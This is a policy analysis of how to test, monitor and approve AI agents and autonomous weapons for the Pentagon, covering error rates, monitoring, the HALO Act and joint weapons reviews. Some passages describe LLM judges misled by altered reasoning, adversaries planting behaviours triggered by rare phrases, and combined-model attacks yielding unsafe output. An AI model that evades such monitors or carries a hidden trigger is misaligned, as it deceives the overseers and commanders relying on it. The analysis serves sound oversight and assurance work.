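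Error correction improves the odds further. If a checker catches nine in ten errors and the agent then corrects them, 98% of 20-step plans will have no errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that took at least three answers from a model for each move of a 20-disk puzzle and chose among them by vote. It completed more than a million steps without an error.

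Voting helps much less if the voters make the same mistakes. Three copies of a model that read the same outdated map will agree to use a bridge that has since been destroyed. In one account, two Patriot batteries similarly both mistook a Navy jet for a missile. A puzzle also has a well-defined right move, which a battle plan seldom does. An agent that only rereads its own work is not a dependable checker either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, reports that self-correction without an outside check does not reliably make a model's reasoning more accurate and can make it worse.

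Another remedy is to let an agent return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by saving copies of the agent's context and working environment, which raised success rates on long engineering tasks. A headquarters could rewind a draft plan in the same way, but it could not undo an order that troops have already carried out, so independent checks matter most just before an irreversible step.

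### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They set out ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a defined role and operating conditions | Tests sampled from a declared range of situations | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
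| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Records of every step, checked against rules or by experts | Labelling steps is slow and costly |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Precise rules and a tested checker between model and tools | Many goals are too vague to write as rules |
| Monitors can tell real change from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting state | A good average can hide severe failures |
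| Investigators can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and experiments that alter the memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what changed its behaviour |
| Corrections spread in time | Tests of whether the agent drops false information and everything derived from it | Damage can build up before every copy is corrected |
| Testers can measure how a team of agents differs from its parts | Tests of whole teams connected in different ways | The number of combinations grows quickly |
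| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Trials with deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no fixed specification |
| Investigators can trace a failure to its origin | Planted faults and records of each handover | Checks may pass a well-formed but false message |
| Monitors can detect unexpected group behaviour | Stress tests and long-term monitoring of the team | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

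The first claim adapts a practice from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and sample their tests from that range. A declaration for a planning agent might allow it to propose supply routes for one division, using six named databases, but not to propose targets. Unlike a self-driving car, the agent would face an enemy trying to push it outside those limits.

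Experts can read only so many records of an agent's runs, so developers increasingly use another language model to grade them. These judges are easy to mislead. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to find suspicious runs, but not to certify an agent.

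The third claim is the closest to the run-time assurance that protected the X-62A. A checker could enforce the rule that no unit screening the main attack moves without an officer's approval, which would have stopped the dangerous reassignment in the imaginary headquarters. An instruction such as "follow the commander's intent" is too vague for a checker to enforce.

Teams of agents should be tested as a whole because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In an experiment the paper describes, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although either model alone produced it less than 3% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a military staff system, but it supports the rule that a team's approval should be reviewed again when an agent is added. Small improvements in teams are hard to measure, however. For seven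 of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

### Evidence that expires in service

Several of these claims need data that testers can collect only while the agent is in use. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding an agent as a continuing decision. Each approval should state when it expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, an approval might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as a new data feed is connected or an alarm signals a change in behaviour.

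One way to detect such a change is to keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests. Operators regularly give the copy a sample of the working agent's inputs and compare the two agents' outputs. If the outputs differ more and more, the working agent's memory has probably changed its behavior. Another approach, used by medical device regulators, is to approve a limited range of changes in advance and require a new review for any others.

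Monitoring an agent after approval requires a lot of data. Suppose 5% of an agent's plans contained a serious error when testers approved it. Reviewers now check 100 plans a month and raise an alarm if they find ten or more with serious errors. If the error rate is still 5%, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If it has doubled to 10%, they will raise the alarm in only about 55% of months. Checking more plans would help, but skilled officers would have to do it during a campaign.

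The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models makes this harder. A new model invalidates much of the baseline monitors compare against, and the frozen copy then represents a model no longer in service. An expiry date also works only if the headquarters can manage without the agent. Staff who have not planned by hand for a year will be under great pressure to keep using it after its approval lapses.

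### Can anyone assure a commercial general-purpose model?

Agents usually run on models that companies also sell to the public. In August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are among the eight companies whose systems may run on the Pentagon's most highly classified networks (SOFX, *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks*, 2026).

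*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, argues that nobody can assure such systems in the abstract, because their safety depends on the specific use and conditions. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type and have no test for vehicles in general. A model's scores on puzzles and general tasks are weak evidence that it can plan an attack. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, is also weak evidence unless someone has first defined what counts as harm in the intended use.

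Khlaaf and Myers West also want public bodies, rather than AI companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers grade safety equipment by its chance of failing when needed. The lowest of the four grades allows a failure rate of up to 10%, so a 20-step agent that fails 18% of the time would not qualify. The highest requires a rate below 0.01%, and showing that would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. These grades apply to protective equipment. Someone still has to set a limit for planning aids, though it might reasonably be less strict if people check their work.

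They also object that errors accumulate when one AI system feeds another. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, gave an example in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Citing an Associated Press investigation, she said that a language model used by the Israeli military had confused an Arabic word for a payment with "payload", which put people on a target list. If nobody had caught the mistake, the next program in the chain would have treated those names as established targets.

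Richard and colleagues offer the best reply, and they accept most of this argument. They agree that confidence can only apply to a particular role under stated conditions, so they would test the assembled system in that role instead of the model in general. Authorities can certify aircraft that contain mass-produced computer chips because engineers show that the chips work as part of that aircraft. Similarly, testers could examine a commercial model as one part of a supply-planning agent with fixed tools and a checker.

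An AI model differs from a chip because its supplier can replace it after installation, so the Pentagon would need contracts that fix the version. An enemy can also tamper with the public data that models learn from. If the enemy plants a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers, the agent could still pass every test of its role. A checker might block a forbidden action that resulted, but it could not detect bad advice that broke no rule. Partly because of this danger, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models. Using several suppliers would at least reduce the risk that every agent fails in the same way.

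The reply weakens the institute's case for a moratorium on all military uses of AI, since testers could plausibly assure an agent that drafts supply routes for an officer to check. It is a much weaker defense of Agent Network, whose announced purpose is broad and includes targeting. The Pentagon has not published a defined role, a set of operating conditions or test results that would let outsiders judge its promise of rigorous testing.

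### The missing evidence on human supervision

Richard and colleagues had access only to public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also chose their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the methods they recommend come from recent papers, and nobody has tried these methods in a military headquarters.

The largest omission is that none of the ten claims addresses whether an officer can supervise an agent. Evidence for that requires experiments with human subjects, which the reviewed documents did not cover. The team adds that such experiments depend on the stability tests, since nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right. The omission matters because the Pentagon's main safeguard is the commander who makes every decision.

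Research from other fields suggests that the Patriot crews' difficulties were not unusual. In studies the paper summarises, the time available to intervene often predicts success better than experience does. Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record how often officers reject the agent's recommendations, and why. Testers could also plant flawed plans among the agent's proposals, as they could have planted civilians' files among Lavender's targets.

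Supervision may fail simply because an agent produces more plans than people can check. Suppose an agent produces one plan a minute, 18% of its plans contain an error, and an officer needs five minutes to check one properly. In an hour the agent produces 60 plans, about 11 of them flawed. The officer can check 12 and, with perfect judgement, will find about two of the flawed ones. The other nine go forward unless the headquarters adds four more officers or slows the agent down, which would give up some of the speed the Pentagon advertises.

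## Proposals for assessing weapons across disciplines

Lawyers judging whether commanders could use an AI agent lawfully need to know how often the agent is right and how well officers can supervise it. Multidisciplinary assessment combines such evidence into one judgement on a system. Since 2025, researchers have proposed organising it around a database of each weapon's autonomous functions, a team led by Pentagon staff has proposed a single assurance case, and a US senator has proposed a law that would require senior officials to decide together.

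### A database of autonomous functions

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues that governments cannot usefully regulate autonomous weapons as a class. Engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and the label "autonomous" is a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon is. Few people object to a robot that plans its own path. An anti-personnel mine can kill the wrong person without any AI, and software that only advises people may still contribute to many civilian deaths.

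One proposal is to assess each of a weapon's functions separately, such as facial recognition or obstacle avoidance. An international public database would have an entry for each function that describes it, lists its uses and the programming techniques behind it, and flags known risks.

The developer of each weapon would also keep a more detailed, probably secret, database with 11 headings for every function in that weapon. Four headings match those of the public database but apply to the particular weapon. Two more cover the function's internal components, such as sensors and code, and the external things it depends on, such as networks and users' inputs. The other five are stages in the weapon's life: design, purchase and manufacture, TEVV, training, and deployment. For each stage, developers would record what could go wrong and what the people working on it should watch for.

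Developers would also record how the functions affect one another. A weapon with eight autonomous functions has 88 headings to fill in and 28 pairs of functions that might interact, and one with 12 has 132 headings and 66 pairs. Developers are unlikely to examine every pair closely, so it makes sense to start with functions that share data or move the same controls.

Conn and colleagues built the database on two earlier models. One, "chain of responsibility", is a legal model that Assaad and Brendan Walker-Munro applied to teams of people and machines in 2023. It gives everyone who works with a system a duty to make their own part of the work reasonably safe. After an accident, investigators examine the system's whole life to find where someone broke that duty. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong man because a company mislabelled the photographs used to train the drone's software. Investigators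 would look beyond the operator who confirmed the match and ask who labelled the photographs, who accepted the test report, and who decided that operators needed only a day of training.

The other model is the 2024 lifecycle framework from the standards association of IEEE, a professional body for engineers. It identifies the main points at which people make decisions about a defence system, and the legal, ethical and technical problems that arise at those points. An army could use the framework to identify when someone has to make a decision, and chain of responsibility to establish that person's duties to others. Conn and colleagues compare this approach with aviation, where investigators of a mid-air collision look for failures at every earlier stage as well as in the cockpit.

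Under the proposal, the developer's database should show who is responsible at each stage, but none of the 11 headings is for a name. The proposal describes the list as a starting point, and a heading for the person responsible would be easy to add.

### One assurance case for every reviewer

Separate Pentagon offices already review performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, but they work largely in isolation, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, complain that developers have to repeat tests or write several slightly different reports to satisfy parallel offices.

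Separate reviews can also miss faults that fall between two fields. In one of their examples, a security team attacks a robot's software in familiar ways but does not try misleading its AI with altered sensor data. A safety board then confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable, without considering that such data could make it move dangerously. Both groups end up approving an unsafe robot.

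These faults are harder to notice because the disciplines use different vocabularies. Security staff talk about threats and exploits, safety engineers about hazards and mishaps, and lawyers about compliance with directives. Two offices may report the same danger without realising that it is the same one.

Kapusta and colleagues want all these reviewers to contribute to one assurance case (a set of claims, evidence and argument). Its main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do what its users intend without unacceptable risks at any point in its life. Developers divide this into smaller claims and work through three phases:

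- To prepare, they describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, write the claims, and settle what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it.
- To establish assurance, they test the system, correct faults and test again until the relevant people accept the main claim.
- To maintain it, they monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone finds a risk nobody expected.

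The existing offices would remain, and their test reports and hazard analyses would become evidence in the shared case. But the framework does not specify an acceptable level of risk or assign responsibilities, and it lets developers set the criteria by which others accept their system. Kapusta and colleagues concede that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it.

### A drone that recognises faces

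Conn and colleagues work through a hypothetical example in which an army is considering a small attack drone that uses facial recognition. An officer loads photographs of an enemy general onto the drone, which flies over a town and compares the faces in its camera feed with the photographs. When it finds a match, it sends a picture to its operator, who has ten seconds to confirm or reject the match before the man walks out of view. If the operator confirms the match, the drone attacks.

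The database entry distinguishes three tasks that a seller might call by the same name. Authentication means checking that a person is who the system expects. Identification means finding a particular person in a public place, and classification means picking out everyone with some characteristic, such as glasses. Conn and colleagues also tell testers to ask what a recognition rate of 96% means.

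The answer depends partly on how many people the drone is looking for. Suppose the software wrongly matches a stranger to a given wanted man once in 10,000 comparisons, and the drone sees 1,000 strangers on a flight. If it is looking only for the general, it will make a false match on about one flight in ten. If officers load photographs of 500 men, the same code has a 4.9% chance of matching each stranger to at least one of them (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰), and the drone will make about 49 false matches per flight.

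Four reviewers would ask different questions about this drone.

| Reviewer | Questions | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How often does the software match the right man, and how often a stranger? Do disguises or decoys fool it? | Flights over volunteers at realistic heights and in realistic light |
| Human-factors specialist | Can an operator spot a false match in ten seconds? Does a confident score sway the operator? | Trials with tired operators and planted false matches |
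| Lawyer | Is the man a lawful target? Could the operator see that he was wounded or surrendering, and who was near him? | The other reviewers' results and the pictures operators see |
| Commander | Does the drone find its target often enough to be worth sending? What happens under jamming? | Trials with ordinary units and real jammers |

Some of their answers would conflict. The engineer would want the camera to zoom in. If the software needs 100 pixels across a face 15 centimetres wide, a picture 4,000 pixels wide can cover only six metres. If the warhead can kill people ten metres away, the operator cannot see everyone it endangers. The lawyer would ask for a wider view, but the software could then no longer recognise the general. A second camera would satisfy both, but its weight would shorten the drone's range, so the commander might object.

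They would also disagree about how close a match has to be. Suppose the engineer reports these results for three settings of the software:

| Setting | Chance of finding the general if he is there | Strangers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 1 in 500 |
| Medium | 85% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Strict | 60% | 1 in 50,000 |

The commander wants at least an 80% chance of finding the general, and the lawyer will accept no more than one wrongly attacked stranger in 10,000. The software cannot meet both demands by itself. At the medium setting, however, operators could bring the rate of wrongly attacked strangers down to 1 in 10,000 by rejecting half of the false matches. The human-factors specialist would therefore need to test whether operators can do this without rejecting too many correct matches. If they also rejected one correct match in ten, the chance of finding the general would fall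 to about 77%, below the commander's minimum.

The worst conflict is over what the drone should do if jamming cuts its link. The commander may want it to attack by itself, but the trials of operators would then no longer support the lawyer's approval. Conn and colleagues point out that a person's decision made before the machine recognises anyone is sound only if the situation stays the same in between. The general might by then have surrendered or boarded a bus.

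In a shared assurance case, the reviewers would have to write such disagreements down as claims. One claim might be that the software and the operator together attack no more than one stranger in 10,000, which neither the engineer nor the human-factors specialist could prove alone. The reviewers might also find faults that nobody was responsible for. If the enemy hung portraits of the general on a school gate, the software could correctly recognise his face and security staff could find that nobody had hacked the drone, while the lawyer had assumed that a match means a living man. A reviewer who read the whole argument could notice that no evidence supported the lawyer's assumption.

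An army could sensibly use both the database and the shared case. A database entry on decoys could prompt someone to ask about portraits much earlier, when the design is still easy to change, and the shared case would then show whether anyone had answered.

### What the HALO Act would require

Neither method has legal force. A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would have legal force if passed. His office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) reports extensive consultation on the bill with industry, defence experts and humanitarian organisations.

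Much of the bill would turn Directive 3000.09 into law, including the joint reviews before formal development and before fielding and the new reviews for substantially changed variants. The bill omits the directive's waiver for urgent military need.

Other parts go further than the directive. All covered weapons would need realistic tests, whichever purchasing pathway they took, and testers would have to include a realistic civilian presence. The Pentagon would continuously monitor fielded weapons for changes that required new tests or another legal review, and the operational test director would keep a central record of failures and unintended behaviour. The Pentagon would also have to name a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

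About a year after the bill became law, the defense secretary would have to report which weapons already in use complied. He would have to stop using the others immediately. But he would also have to give any justification for their "continued use", which is hard to reconcile with an immediate stop.

Joint review under the HALO Act is not fully multidisciplinary. The signatories, the same three officials as under the directive, must have a completed legal review and evidence that trained operators can understand the weapon's controls. But the Act does not require tests of whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, so the signatories could approve the face-recognising drone without learning how operators perform when they have ten seconds to decide.

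They might not have to review the drone, because the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously. A lawyer could argue that loading the general's photograph counts as an officer selecting an individual target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous even if it attacks without confirmation. But the bill's text also supports the opposite reading, because it calls a weapon autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, and a drone that picks the general out of a crowd does identify him. The bill separately exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, and systems that are not weapons, so software like Lavender would probably escape joint review.

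### The bill's progress

The HALO Act does not appear to have advanced since the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Two days after that referral, the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which contains different rules for autonomous weapons. These rules largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would write the directive's existing review into law and require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a repository of failures and near misses.

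The committee also adopted much of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly co-sponsored. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly's provision, if it survives, will probably limit how far the Pentagon could loosen the directive under President Trump's June order. The committee's text would require the operational test office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

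Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find that the Senate text leaves unclear whether the directive's waiver would survive. The weaker House version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and include procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for using force. The House also wants a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

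None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version in July, but the Senate voted against opening debate, and Democratic leaders cited the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

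### Whether joint assessment causes delay

A joint decision has to wait for the slowest reviewer. If five offices work in parallel and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵). ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of such delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

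Kapusta and colleagues would answer that separate reviews already cause much of the delay because developers keep repeating tests. Sharing evidence saves work, but requiring everyone's agreement adds waiting. To reduce that waiting, a joint assessment could adopt the sensible rule in Hegseth's memorandum that every approval step should have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route to a higher official.

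The memorandum also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals. If there is none, a reviewer short of time will find it easier to approve a request than to reject it. Requiring signed reasons for both decisions would remove that bias and add little delay.

Frequent software updates are a harder problem. Under the HALO Act, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to meet twice for each material change, which would be impractical every week. A shared assurance case would reduce the work, because developers could see which claims an update affects. New recognition software for the drone would require new evidence about false matches and operators, but not about the battery or the warhead. The officials could then delegate the smaller decisions and keep the ones that affect whom the weapon might attack.

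Some Pentagon officials would rely less on reviews. In October 2026, Owen West and Max Strasiser described a new model for buying autonomous weapons in which competitions, exercises and combat decide which systems the military buys in quantity. New systems "will not be declared ready on paper", they wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They are right that paperwork cannot show that troops can use a weapon. But a competition measures only what its organisers score, so the drone could win one held in an empty field where the only face belonged to the target.

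### Who answers for a joint decision

Shared responsibility can make everyone less careful. Suppose one careful reviewer would find a certain fault 60% of the time. Three reviewers who worked independently and just as carefully would find it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if each relied on the others, and so had only a 25% chance of finding it, the three together would find it 58% of the time, slightly less often than the one careful reviewer.

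A chain of responsibility is a good way to divide accountability among disciplines, provided that somebody records who is responsible for each part. The engineer would be answerable for the test report, the human-factors specialist for the trials with operators, and the commander for the decision to attack. By contrast, the HALO Act defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This could be a general who knows little about it. The rule makes clear who is to blame, but it may not make the people who could have found the fault more careful.

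Reviewers can also do their work well but have no power to act on it, as happened when Patriot's testers found faults that nobody fixed. Basumallik and colleagues see a similar danger in a committee on advanced AI that Congress created in the previous year's defence law. It consists of senior officials but has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. They warn that it could become "a box-checking exercise" if its members do not devote time to it.

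Developers could fill in every heading of the capability database and still field a dangerous weapon, because nobody would have the power to refuse it. Kapusta and colleagues require someone to accept the main claim, but they let each programme decide who. The HALO Act is stronger because a weapon cannot proceed unless all three officials verify it. However, those officials all answer to a defense secretary who may want the weapon fielded quickly. The operational test director, who also reports to Congress, would evaluate weapons under the bill but would not sign the approval. Requiring the director's signature would add some independence, as long as the office kept enough staff to use that authority.

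With more vetoes, reviewers will also hold up more weapons that are sound, including some that would save soldiers' lives. To limit this, a rule could require reviewers to name the claim that lacks evidence whenever they refuse a weapon. Developers would then know what evidence to supply, and a refusal based only on general unease would be easy to recognise.

### No common scale for different risks

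An engineer can express the risk of a false match as a number, but a lawyer cannot do the same for the duty to spare a man who surrenders. None of the three proposals sets a threshold for acceptable risk. Congress also set none when it told a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues understand this choice, since a number in a statute could soon be out of date, but they think the law's vague terms needed more guidance. They also note that the law requires assessments only for systems with at least 500 users a year. A powerful targeting tool with 50 users could therefore be exempt.

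The reviewers do not need a common scale, however, if each sets a minimum before the tests begin and the weapon has to meet every one. Averaging their judgements would be a mistake. If the drone scored nine out of ten for reliability, ease of use and military value but two for compliance with the law, its average would be 7.25 even though it would be unlawful to use.

Sometimes no design meets all the minimums, as with the drone's camera. The army then has to narrow the drone's permitted use, for example to open country where the general travels with only his soldiers, or decide not to buy it. Joint assessment would show commanders which of their colleagues' requirements they were being asked to give up, though it would not make the choice easier.

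### Secrecy

Reviewers from several fields would all need security clearances and access to a company's software, and each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. An enemy could also search a public database for weaknesses, though this risk seems small if the entries stay general. For example, the public database could include the fact that disguises can defeat facial recognition, which is already common knowledge, while a record of which disguise defeats a particular drone would stay in the developer's secret database.

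Secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to know whether anyone did the assessment properly. Conn and colleagues only encourage developers and governments to add what they learn to the public database, and an army has little reason to publicise its weapons' faults. Congress has partly remedied this by requiring the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 defence law, the Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days when it waives the directive's review, in an unclassified document that gives the reasons. Basumallik and colleagues propose a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

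### How much evidence there is

The most serious weakness is that nobody has shown joint assessment produces safer weapons. Neither Conn and colleagues nor Kapusta and colleagues report a trial of their method. The Pentagon has disclosed too little about the directive's joint reviews for outsiders to compare weapons that went through them with those that did not. The X-62A is an encouraging example, since engineers, pilots and safety staff all influenced what flew, but it was a single research aircraft with a safety pilot aboard.

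Directly comparing joint assessment with separate reviews would take a long time. If 30% of separately reviewed weapons had a serious fault after fielding, and joint assessment halved that share, researchers would need about 120 weapons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the Pentagon's major programmes could supply.

An army could test joint assessment within weeks by planting faults in the files of an imaginary weapon. A joint team and a set of separate reviewers would both look for the faults, and the organisers would record how many each group found and how long it took. If the joint team did no better at finding faults that involve more than one field, the main argument for joint assessment would be much weaker. Until someone runs such a test, that argument rests mostly on past failures that joint assessment might have prevented.

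### The REAIM commission and the UN decision

The Dutch government launched an international commission on military AI, GC REAIM, in 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its 18 members include the engineer Mary Cummings and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) recommends building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage of development, and into the military organisations that use it. Conn, Assaad and Tessier were among the commission's expert advisers, so its support for assessing a system throughout its life is not independent of theirs.

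The commission's most useful addition is a central network of experts to help governments that lack their own specialists. A small country may have one lawyer who reviews weapons and nobody who studies how operators use them, so it needs outside help to do a joint assessment. The network could also maintain "trusted repositories", and the public database of autonomous functions would fit well there.

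GC REAIM also wants states to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility and rigorous testing. Each government would write its own policy, so it could approve its own weapons under lenient rules. The commission calls for a legally binding commitment only on nuclear weapons, to ensure that humans decide whether to authorise their use. Even there, it would accept national policy declarations instead of an international agreement.

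The UN conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026 did not create a binding duty either. If diplomats used the next two years of talks to restore the deleted requirement that such weapons work predictably and reliably, joint assessment would matter more, because a government would need engineers' evidence as well as a legal opinion to show that a weapon was reliable.

The talks also concern autonomous weapons as a class, which Conn and colleagues consider the wrong basis for regulation. Even a strict treaty on such weapons might not cover software that recommends targets to people. For now, the closest treaty obligation is the legal weapons review under Article 36, which does not specify whom the lawyers must consult.
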